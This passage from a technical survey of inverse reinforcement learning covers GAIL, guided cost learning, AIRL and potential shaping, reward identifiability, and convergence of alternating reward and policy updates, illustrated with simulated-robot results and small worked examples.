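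| Task | Trajectories | Expert | Cloning | Linear, ball | Linear, simplex | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 |

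GAIL almost always scored at least 70% on the physics tasks other than Reacher, regardless of the number of demonstrations, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. On Humanoid it matched the expert with 80 trajectories, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60% even with 240. The linear methods did well on Hopper, but on Ant they did far worse than random actions, which have an unscaled score of about −70. Those failures fit the encoding argument, since a fixed list of features may not be able to express a reward that explains a four-legged gait.

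On the three classic tasks, GAIL sometimes tied with the baselines at pole balancing and several times scored slightly below methods using linear rewards on the mountain-car task, although the paper's text describes it as always better. GAIL's returns also varied widely between runs when it had few demonstrations. On Walker with four trajectories, the standard deviation across 50 runs of the trained policy was 2,848, more than half the average return.

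Reacher was the exception. With four trajectories, GAIL averaged −67.2, worse than both random actions (−43.2) and behavioural cloning (−11.0). An entropy weight of 0.001 improved GAIL's average to −32.4, still well below cloning's. With 11 trajectories, the two methods performed about equally well.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. For Humanoid, 80 trajectories contain about 4,000 state-action pairs, but training ran for 1,500 rounds with 50,000 new pairs in each, or 75 million in total. Most of the other physics tasks took 25 million. Ho and Ermon reported that this was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to perform every action. They suggested starting from a cloned policy to shorten training.

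## Recovering a reusable reward from the discriminator

GAIL's reward becomes constant once its policy matches the expert, so it can't train a second policy. A reusable reward would help whenever the expert's recorded actions no longer work, for example after a robot loses a leg or someone moves a wall. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) notes that GAIL never separates the reward from the rest of the classifier, so the policy is its only lasting product. The paper proposes giving the classifier the policy's probabilities, so that only the reward is left to learn. This approach builds on guided cost learning, a method for training robots that estimates the policy's half of the reward gradient from samples.

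### Guided cost learning

Dual ascent needs the soft-optimal policy for every reward it tries. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, found a way to use a policy that is only partly trained. They started from the trajectory model, in which a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ has probability $p_\theta(\tau) = \exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$. The normaliser $Z$ sums $\exp(R_\theta)$ over all possible trajectories. As before, this formula is safe when transitions are deterministic. The reward gradient is

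$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\bigr]$$

The recordings supply the first average. *Importance sampling* supplies the second by drawing trajectories from some other distribution $q$ and weighting each by $w(\tau)=\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/q(\tau)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[w\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_q[w]}$$

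The unknown $Z$ cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. In the three-action example, suppose the rewards have moved to 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233 after one step, but the policy is still uniform. The rescaled weights are 0.464, 0.281 and 0.255. These are exactly the soft-optimal probabilities, so the gradient is right even though the policy is out of date. Without the weights, the policy's half of the gradient would stay at a third for each action, so the gradient would never change and the rewards would grow without limit. Some earlier methods dropped the weights, and Finn, Levine and Abbeel found that this did not recover the true distribution on a toy problem with a known answer.

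With few samples, the estimate is poor if $q$ rarely produces high-reward trajectories, because a handful of samples then carry almost all the weight. The best choice of $q$ is $p_\theta$. Guided cost learning therefore takes a few entropy-regularised policy improvement steps between reward updates and samples from the updated policy. It also adds the demonstrations to the samples. Leaving them out of small batches often made the objective unbounded, since the reward could rise on expert trajectories with no samples there to offset the increase.

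In the experiments, a PR2 robot had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the robot's arm. A hand-written reward for the plate task had produced movements so aggressive that the robot cracked a plate. The comparison method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also weights its samples but never adapts the distribution they come from.

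| Task | Relative entropy method | Policy trained while the reward was still learning | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The rewards were neural networks trained with two extra penalties, one for sudden changes in reward along a trajectory and one for demonstrations whose reward did not rise steadily. Policies trained with a much simpler reward function never succeeded at pouring.

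The last column shows the results of reusing the learned reward, which largely failed on the harder task. Finn, Levine and Abbeel concluded that on complex tasks the learned reward explains the demonstrations only near the trajectories the method has sampled. For such tasks, they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward, as GAIL's users do.

### Putting the policy's density inside the classifier

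The best classifier between expert trajectories and policy trajectories outputs $p_E(\tau)/(p_E(\tau)+q(\tau))$, where $p_E$ is the expert's distribution. GAIL's network has to learn this whole expression. The learner already knows $q$, however, because $q$ comes from its own policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues insert the known value and use the reward to model the unknown part:

$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)+q(\tau)}$$

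The discriminator's logit is $R_\theta(\tau)-\log Z-\log q(\tau)$. The discriminator is therefore an ordinary classifier with a trainable bias, $-\log Z$, and a known quantity, $\log q(\tau)$, subtracted from its input. "A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" proves three facts about this discriminator.

1. The value of $Z$ that minimises the classifier's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the true normaliser.
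2. With that $Z$, the classifier's gradient with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient that guided cost learning uses.
3. If the policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, the policy maximises expected return plus entropy, as it does in guided cost learning.

The third fact is immediate, because $\log D-\log(1-D)$ is the logit, and the average of $-\log q$ is the policy's entropy. The second follows from the discriminator gradient in the previous section, which weights expert samples by $1-D$ and policy samples by $D$. Multiplying out and collecting the terms with $D$ gives

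$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[(1-D)\nabla_\theta R_\theta\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[D\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[2D\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta\bigr]$$

where $\mu$ is an equal mixture of expert and policy samples. From the definition of $D$,

$$2D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1Z\exp R_\theta(\tau)+\tfrac12\,q(\tau)}$$

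$2D$ is the model's density divided by an estimate of the mixture's density, so it can serve as an importance weight. Weighting samples from the mixture by $2D$ turns their average into an estimate of the average under $p_\theta$, which is the second term of the reward gradient.

The denominator uses the current model in place of the expert's unknown density, so the estimate is exact only when the model already fits the expert. This inexactness does little harm when the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, because $q$ then equals the model's density and $D$ is one half for every trajectory, whatever the expert does. The classifier's gradient is exactly half the reward gradient, so the step is half as large but in the right direction. If the policy lags behind the reward, the direction can also be wrong.

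In the three-action example, the classifier is optimal at the same rewards that dual ascent reaches. These rewards don't depend on the policy, because the formula for $D$ already accounts for it. They therefore still rank the actions at the end of training, when the policy matches the expert and $D$ is one half everywhere.

A learner that can compute $q$ could skip adversarial training and raise the probability of the demonstrations directly, as behavioural cloning does. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that adversarial training still helps when the policy is too simple to reproduce the expert's whole distribution. If the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a simple cloned policy may average the two and steer into the obstacle. A reward network can more easily represent both routes, and a policy trained on that reward can learn to take one of them.

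### From trajectories to single actions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported the first experiments with this classifier in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With 50 demonstrations per task, it was ineffective on every task except swinging up a pendulum. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it scored −671, compared with 1,811 for the expert and −988 for random actions. A trajectory's density is a product of many action probabilities, so small differences multiply. If two policies' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, their trajectory densities differ by a factor of about 21,000. Fu and colleagues also found that a classifier of whole trajectories overfits easily.

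Their method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), classifies single state-action pairs:

$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)=f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the entropy bonus is again built in. When the policy matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half, which requires $f_\theta(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. If the expert is soft-optimal for a true reward $r$, the log-probability of its action is the soft *advantage* $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the value of taking the action now minus the soft value of the state. A deterministic expert would again push some values of $f_\theta$ towards minus infinity. The page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, in the documentation of the software library imitation, accordingly states that the expert's policy must be stochastic.

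The change to single pairs gives up part of what Finn, Christiano and colleagues had gained. For a policy that doesn't yet match the expert, the best $f$ is

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

where $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ are the discounted time that the expert and the policy spend in state $s$. The classifier knows the policy's action probabilities but not how often the policy visits each state, so this ratio ends up in $f$. It disappears only when the two spend equal time in every state.

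Gleave and Toyer prove that AIRL's classifier gradient is half the reward gradient in deterministic, undiscounted problems if $f$ is already the soft advantage of some reward and the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. However, $f$ is not guaranteed to remain an advantage during training, and practitioners routinely use AIRL with discounting. They therefore offer the theorem as an intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges.

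AIRL imitated the expert about as well as GAIL did. Its policies scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,643 for GAIL's, and 1,239 on Ant, a four-legged walker, compared with 1,359.

### Potential shaping

An advantage describes what to do in one particular environment. The reason is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

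Along a run, the reward added for entering a state cancels the reward subtracted for leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that no other additive change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the learner doesn't know the environment's dynamics. Gleave and Toyer show that this change also preserves soft-optimal policies.

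For the cleaning robot, $\Phi$ is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The table shows the shaping term averaged over the possible next rooms.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, move | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen, move | 0.8 | 0 |

The expert's return is 3.5 and the coin-tosser's is 1.38 under both rewards, so we can't tell the two rewards apart from recordings made in this flat. They lead to different behaviour if the kitchen door is locked. A robot in the hall should then stay put and save its battery under the true reward, but the shaped table gives it 0.4 for every attempt to get through, so it pushes at the door forever.

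The fault comes from attaching the bonus to the action. If the robot earned the shaping term only for the room it actually reached, a failed attempt would earn no bonus, and the reward would be correct in any flat. AIRL's $f(s,a)$ has the same fault as the table, because the advantage is the true reward shaped with $\Phi=V$ and averaged over next states. For the soft-optimal robot, $f$ in the hall is −0.43 for moving and −1.04 for staying, so it also favours pushing at the locked door.

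Fu and colleagues make the same point with a three-state example, and claim that a reward can be correct under all dynamics only if it depends solely on the current state. This claim is too strong, because adding a shaping term computed from the actual next state also leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics. Their example works because its shaping term depends on the action instead of the actual next state.

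### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's full version splits $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=\underbrace{g(s)}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\gamma h(s')-h(s)}_{\text{shaping}}$$

The network $g$ represents the reward for being in a state, and $h$ can absorb any reward shaping. The two networks train together as parts of the discriminator. After training, the user keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

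Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a single possible outcome. The advantage is then $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which has the same form as $f$. Setting the two equal and collecting the terms for each state gives

$$\bigl[g(s)-h(s)\bigr]-\bigl[r(s)-V(s)\bigr]=\gamma\bigl[V(s')-h(s')\bigr]$$

The left side doesn't involve $s'$, so the right side must be the same for every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. If $s$ leads to both $x$ and $y$, then $V-h$ takes the same value at $x$ and $y$. If $y$ shares a predecessor with $z$, the value at $z$ is the same too. Fu and colleagues call an environment *decomposable* when chains of shared predecessors link all its states. In such an environment $V-h$ is constant, so $h$ equals the value function up to a constant, and $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

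Gleave and Toyer give an example of a grid where decomposability fails. Its cells are coloured like a chessboard, and every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell. Every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so no chain links the two colours. Because every path alternates between them, an extra reward of 1 on all white cells adds the same amount to every path from a given start, and AIRL can't detect such an error in $g$. If the next environment lets the agent stand still, the error rewards it for stopping on a white cell. A "stay" action in the training environment would have linked the colours and ruled this out. Fu and colleagues state that all their test environments are decomposable, while Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard simulated robots and Atari games are.

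With random transitions, $f$ may be unable to equal the advantage. When the robot starts in the hall and remains there, it has either chosen to stay or tried to leave and failed. The advantages of those two actions are −1.04 and −0.43, but $f$ has the same value for both because it depends only on the two states. Fu and colleagues suggest reading $f$ in random environments as a one-sample estimate of the advantage, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

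The theorem also assumes that AIRL finds the global optimum and that the true reward does not depend on actions. The robot's true reward penalizes battery use, which no function of the room alone can express. On HalfCheetah, restricting $g$ to states reduced AIRL's imitation score from 1,840 to 892.

### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues ran two transfer tests. In the first, a point had to move around a wall in a small maze to reach a goal. The opening was on one side of the wall during training and on the other during the test. In the second, Ant learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the frozen reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

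| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory classifier | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory classifier | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, moved unchanged | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.5 | 315.5 |

Only AIRL's state-only reward transferred. In the maze, training on it worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, while the other learned rewards favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn its body to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. However, it scored well under half of what training on the true reward achieved.

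The most informative comparison is between AIRL's two rows, because they differ only in the reward's inputs. GAIL's row gives little evidence about rewards, since Fu and colleagues transferred its policy instead of training a new one on its discriminator. The reward term $g$ was a linear function of its inputs, and only the shaping term used a neural network. A linear reward is less able to overfit, which may have helped it transfer.

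Keeping the reward stable took another measure. Fu and colleagues describe rewards that "forget" because the classifier trains against the current policy and loses the signal that steered earlier policies away from bad behaviour. A new policy that starts from scratch then repeats those early mistakes without useful correction. They reduced the problem by training the classifier on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds. Researchers have since applied AIRL to language models. The next section describes a 2026 comparison that retrained policies from scratch on AIRL's rewards.

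A better policy optimiser does not necessarily give a better reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) replaces AIRL's policy optimiser with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored samples and so needs less interaction with the environment. This change significantly improved imitation but made AIRL worse at recovering transferable rewards.

### What one environment leaves open

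AIRL's difficulties are partly the algorithm's own and partly a lack of information in the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, isolate the second part by assuming that the learner knows the expert's policy and the environment perfectly. The expert maximises return plus $\lambda$ times its causal entropy, and the learner knows $\lambda$. They proved that for any choice of numbers $v(s)$, one per state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its value function:

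$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Counting unknowns explains the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy provides only $k-1$ independent numbers in each state, because its probabilities sum to one, so $n$ numbers remain free. The flat has four rewards, and a perfectly known policy leaves two numbers free. AIRL's unsplit solution, $f=\log\pi_E$, is the case $v=0$ and $\lambda=1$. Both this solution and the true reward, which has $v=V$, explain the expert in the training environment. Any two rewards in the set differ by potential shaping, averaged over next states.

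A state-only reward has only $n$ unknowns, so AIRL's restriction to such rewards can identify a single one in a decomposable environment. That reward is reliable only to the extent that the true reward doesn't depend on actions.

An expert that never randomises gives less information about its reward than one that does, because its recordings show which action is best in a state but not by how much. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that infinitely many rewards may fit such an expert's policy in a fixed environment.

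Cao and colleagues' result also assumes recordings of every state. A soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, but real recordings are finite and miss some. If the flat had a bathroom that the expert never entered, the classifier would lower the bathroom's reward only while the policy still went there. Once the policy stopped, that reward would change only as a side effect of updates elsewhere in the network. Its final value would roughly reflect how low it had to go to keep this policy out, whether the expert avoided the room because it was dangerous or merely because it was clean.

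Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several kinds of data, including people's comparisons between trajectories, leave the reward ambiguous even in unlimited amounts. They judge a data source by what the reward will be used for, and the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for that use. For example, shaping attached to actions does no harm when the reward is used to train another policy in the same flat, but it does once someone locks the door.

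All these results assume that the model of the expert is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. In the formula above, assuming twice the true $\lambda$ only doubles every reward that fits, but other errors are worse. For example, if a person absent-mindedly wanders out of the kitchen, a model that treats all behaviour as soft-optimal implies that something about the hall attracts them.

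### Several environments or discount factors

Observing one policy isn't enough to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. A second environment can help if it changes where the actions lead but keeps the rewards the same. Suppose we observe the soft-optimal robot in its usual flat and again with the kitchen door locked, taking $\lambda=1$. When the door is locked, neither action affects the future, so the robot's choice depends only on the battery. It tries the door with probability 0.45, and the log-odds are exactly −0.2, the reward penalty for an attempt. In the usual flat, it tries the door with probability 0.65, and the log-odds are 0.61. The increase of 0.81 must come from the chance of reaching the kitchen. That chance is 3/4, discounted by 0.8, so the kitchen's value is about 1.35 above the hall's. Given this difference in value, Cao and colleagues'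 formula gives all four rewards up to a shared constant, including the gap of 1 between staying in the kitchen and staying in the hall.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two soft-optimal experts that share a reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Applying the formula to each expert and equating the two rewards gives $nk$ linear equations for the $2n$ unknown state values. If enough of these equations are independent, they determine the reward up to a constant. In the flat, a second robot with any other discount factor would also be enough, because it would weigh the kitchen's future rewards differently against the same battery penalty. For experts that don't randomise, Amin and Singh recover a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor by using several suitably chosen environments.

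In practice, the second environment must differ enough from the first. If the two are nearly alike, the equations are close to redundant, and a small error in the estimated action probabilities becomes a large error in the reward. The two experts must also share a reward, which is hard to check when the experts are people.

A task with a fixed last step can make a second environment unnecessary. If the reward function is the same at every step, a soft-optimal expert behaves differently as the end approaches, because fewer future rewards remain to influence its choices. Cao and colleagues show that observing these changes can identify the reward up to a constant, provided the learner knows the reward for the final state. In a deterministic environment, this works if the agent can stay put in the starting state and can reach every state within $d$ steps, and the task lasts at least $d+1$ steps.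 The reward on the chessboard grid still cannot be identified, because the agent can never reach both colours in the same number of steps.

Prior knowledge can also help identify the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that identifies the reward exactly if the learner knows some policy whose average reward is zero in every state. This gives one equation per state, as many as there are free numbers. One example is a policy that always takes an "off" action with zero reward. If the assumption is false, the method still returns a single reward, but the wrong one. In the flat, assuming that "stay" has zero reward everywhere would erase the reward for being in the kitchen.

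Rawat and Rust also report a 2022 proof that demonstrations from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee that a learned reward transfers to a new environment, even if the reward remains partly ambiguous. The rewards that still fit the demonstrations all lead to the same behaviour there, so the learner can use any of them.

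## Updating the reward before the policy has converged

The reward gradient is exact only if the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, as the envelope argument requires. Dual ascent meets this condition by solving a full reinforcement learning problem before each reward step. That takes too long in large problems, so most methods improve the policy a little, update the reward and repeat. Each reward update is then computed from a policy that is still adapting to earlier rewards.

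### What the inner problem costs

In the two-room flat, soft value iteration finds the soft-optimal policy in a few dozen passes because the learner knows the transition probabilities. A learner that doesn't know them has to find out where the reward is by trial and error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved that in some tasks with $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps, classical inverse reinforcement learning must search for on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions before the gap between its policy's return and the expert's falls below half the best attainable return.

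*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why with a tree-shaped task like the one in the section on early algorithms. The reward model gives 1 to the leaf the expert reaches, but it may also give 1 to another leaf by mistake. To maximise this reward, a policy must search the whole tree for the second leaf. Finding it doesn't improve imitation, since a policy that only did as well as the expert under each reward would imitate just as well.

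### The error from an unfinished policy

Suppose the learner compares the expert with a policy $\pi$ when it should have used the soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$. The gradient it computes minus the exact one is

$$\sum_{s,a}\bigl[\rho_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\bigr]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)$$

The expert's occupancy measure cancels, so more demonstrations cannot reduce this error. Only a better policy can.

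Suppose the cleaning robot's reward weights have reached their true values of 1 and −0.2, but the robot still chooses its actions by coin toss. One round of *soft policy iteration* computes the soft $Q$ values of the current policy, then makes each action's new probability proportional to the exponential of its soft $Q$ value. The table gives the reward gradient for three policies.

| Policy compared with the expert | "In the kitchen" | "Attempts a move" |
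|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing | 1.88 | −1.25 |
| After one round of soft policy iteration | 1.21 | −1.02 |
| Soft-optimal | 1.16 | −1.00 |

One round removes most of the error. With a less up-to-date policy, the reward update can even have the wrong sign. By the tenth step of the three-action example, the second action's reward should be rising slightly, but updating it with a policy that still chose uniformly would lower it by 0.133 per step.

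We can bound the error using the accuracy of the *critic*, the part of the learner that estimates $Q$. Let $E$ be the largest error in the $Q$ values that the policy uses to compute its action probabilities. The log-probabilities are wrong by at most $2E$. An error of that size in every state changes the occupancy measure by a total of at most $2E/(1-\gamma)^2$, because changing an action also changes which states come later. If the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters has length at most $L$, the reward gradient is wrong by at most $2LE/(1-\gamma)^2$. This worst-case bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor multiplying $LE$ is 20,000. After the round of soft policy iteration in the flat, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 1.5, while the actual error is 0.05.

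Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a bound of this kind in a harder setting, where rewards are random variables, the policy can be averse to risk, and the reward model compares whole distributions of returns. They assume without proof that the gradient's bias is at most a constant times the critic error, but they do prove that the critic error stays small if the reward changes slowly.

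### Letting the policy move faster than the reward

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to obtain the first convergence guarantee for nonlinear rewards. Its algorithm alternates one round of soft policy iteration with one reward step, which estimates the reward gradient from one expert trajectory and one trajectory of the new policy.

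Let $E_k$ be the critic error in round $k$, and let $c$ be a constant that limits how much the $Q$ values can change when the reward parameters move by one unit. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$E_k\le\gamma E_{k-1}+2c\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert$$

Each policy update multiplies the old error by $\gamma$, while the latest change to the reward adds new error. If the reward moves a distance $d$ every round, the error settles at no more than $2cd/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10cd$ in the flat and $200cd$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The reward must therefore move slowly enough for the policy to keep up, which is called *two-timescale* updating. For a run of $K$ rounds, Zeng and colleagues set the reward step in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. The average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared length of the reward gradient then both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving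 them takes four times as many rounds.

For a nonlinear reward, the proof guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero, so the parameters may end up at a poor solution. With linear rewards the loss is convex, so the method finds a best-fitting reward. The proof also needs exact $Q$ values, which are unavailable in large problems. The practical version runs some steps of soft actor-critic instead. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that the guarantee doesn't cover this version.

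Zhang and colleagues replace the exact $Q$ values with a network that takes one learning step per reward step. They prove convergence to a best-fitting reward for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Such networks are almost linear in their parameters, so the loss is nearly convex. The error shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to $K^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The earlier theorem covers any reward whose gradient is bounded and changes smoothly, and only its claim about reaching the best reward needs linearity, although Zhang and colleagues write that the guarantee requires linear rewards. Their experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and ran soft actor-critic for ten episodes before each reward step, so their theory doesn't describe those runs either.

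Zeng and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with a single expert trajectory per task. On Ant it scored 4,984, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. On Hopper its lead over GAIL was small, 3,122 to 2,816. They also repeated the disabled-ant test with a state-only reward. A new policy trained on the frozen reward scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward. They list 130.3 for AIRL, the same figure that Fu and colleagues published, so it is probably not from a new run. In the imitation tests, AIRL did so badly even after extensive tuning that Zeng and colleagues left it out of the table.

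IQ-Learn avoids alternating between reward and policy updates by training only a $Q$ function, which determines both a policy and an implied reward. Its implied reward scored −1 on the disabled ant. Zeng and colleagues attribute this score to the $Q$ function's dependence on the original environment's dynamics and to its failure to satisfy the soft value equations exactly.

Other work aims for improvement in every round rather than convergence on average. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses minorisation–maximisation, which repeatedly maximises a simpler function that never exceeds the likelihood and equals it at the current reward. The likelihood therefore cannot fall from one round to the next.

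### Starting from the expert's states

Slow reward updates don't help a policy that cannot find the reward. The demonstrations can help with this search, because they show which states a good policy visits. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues therefore *reset* the learner to such states. Their algorithm NRMM picks a random time step, places the learner in a state the expert visited at that step, tries a random action and follows the current policy to the end of the episode. The results show which action is best in that state. The learner no longer has to reach that state from the start, and the number of interactions per round grows only with $T^3|A|^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

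Policies trained this way may not be optimal for the current reward, but the regret proof for the game between a reward player and a policy player does not require them to be. The proof uses optimality only to ensure that the expert cannot beat the policy in any round. A policy that does as well as the expert satisfies the same inequality, even if some other policy would do far better. Swamy and colleagues call such a policy an "expert-competitive response".

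The drawback is that the policy trains on the expert's states and may later reach others. If its error is $\varepsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, the bound on the lost return is $\varepsilon T^2$, which grows at the same rate as the bound for behavioural cloning, and some constructed tasks attain it. Cloning still has a disadvantage because it treats every wrong action alike. NRMM runs each trial to the end, so it can distinguish a harmless mistake from one that ruins the rest of the run.

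A combined method, FILTER, resets to an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise starts normally. In tests with 25 demonstrations per task, it found good policies much faster than a strengthened version of GAIL in four of five environments. Resetting half the time worked best for walking robots, which also have to learn to accelerate from rest. In mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, resetting every time worked best. Resetting to an expert state is usually possible in a simulator, but not with a physical robot halfway through a stride.

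Storing the expert's transitions alongside the learner's own experience is less demanding. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) trains the critic on both, so it learns that the expert's states are valuable before the policy reaches them. This needs no resets, but the reinforcement learning algorithm must be able to learn from stored data. In tests reported in *The Virtues of Pessimism*, this approach reached 90% of the expert's return on four simulated robots after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

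### Differentiating the mismatch directly

Another approach is to choose a measure of the distance between expert and policy and differentiate it with respect to the reward parameters. Ni and colleagues did this in 2020 with f-IRL, using several divergences between the expert's and the policy's state distributions. The envelope theorem no longer removes the policy's dependence on the reward, so the gradient has to include how the policy changes with the reward.

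For a single decision, the response is easy to work out. Treat the three actions in the worked example as three end states, and measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the expert, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_E)$. Differentiating the softmax gives the improving direction for each reward as

$$\pi(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_E(a)}{\pi(a)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_E)\right]$$

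With a uniform policy this is 0.355, −0.062 and −0.293, compared with 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233 for the usual reward gradient. Swapping the arguments of the divergence recovers the usual gradient exactly. The derivation still assumes that the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, so changing the divergence does not remove the error from a policy that has not converged. Zeng and colleagues note that f-IRL's reported results come from alternating updates without a convergence guarantee, and that the method requires the reward to depend only on the state.

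*Successor feature matching*, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead differentiates the objective with respect to the policy, as IM-REINFORCE did. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted sums of its feature values from a given point onwards, and a network can learn them the same way it learns $Q$ values. Averaged over starting states, they give the policy's feature expectations. The difference between these and the expert's feature expectations sets the reward weights for the next policy update, so the method needs no discriminator.

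The policy doesn't have to be optimal for this reward. But the reward disappears when the policy matches the expert, so it can't be reused.

### Trust region inverse reinforcement learning

The two-timescale methods keep the policy approximately optimal by changing the reward slowly. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces TRIRL, which makes a large provisional reward update, only partly adapts the policy to it, and then moves the reward back to a point where the partly adapted policy is exactly optimal. TRIRL therefore performs dual ascent without solving a full reinforcement learning problem in each round.

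TRIRL looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ H(\pi)-\beta\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}$$

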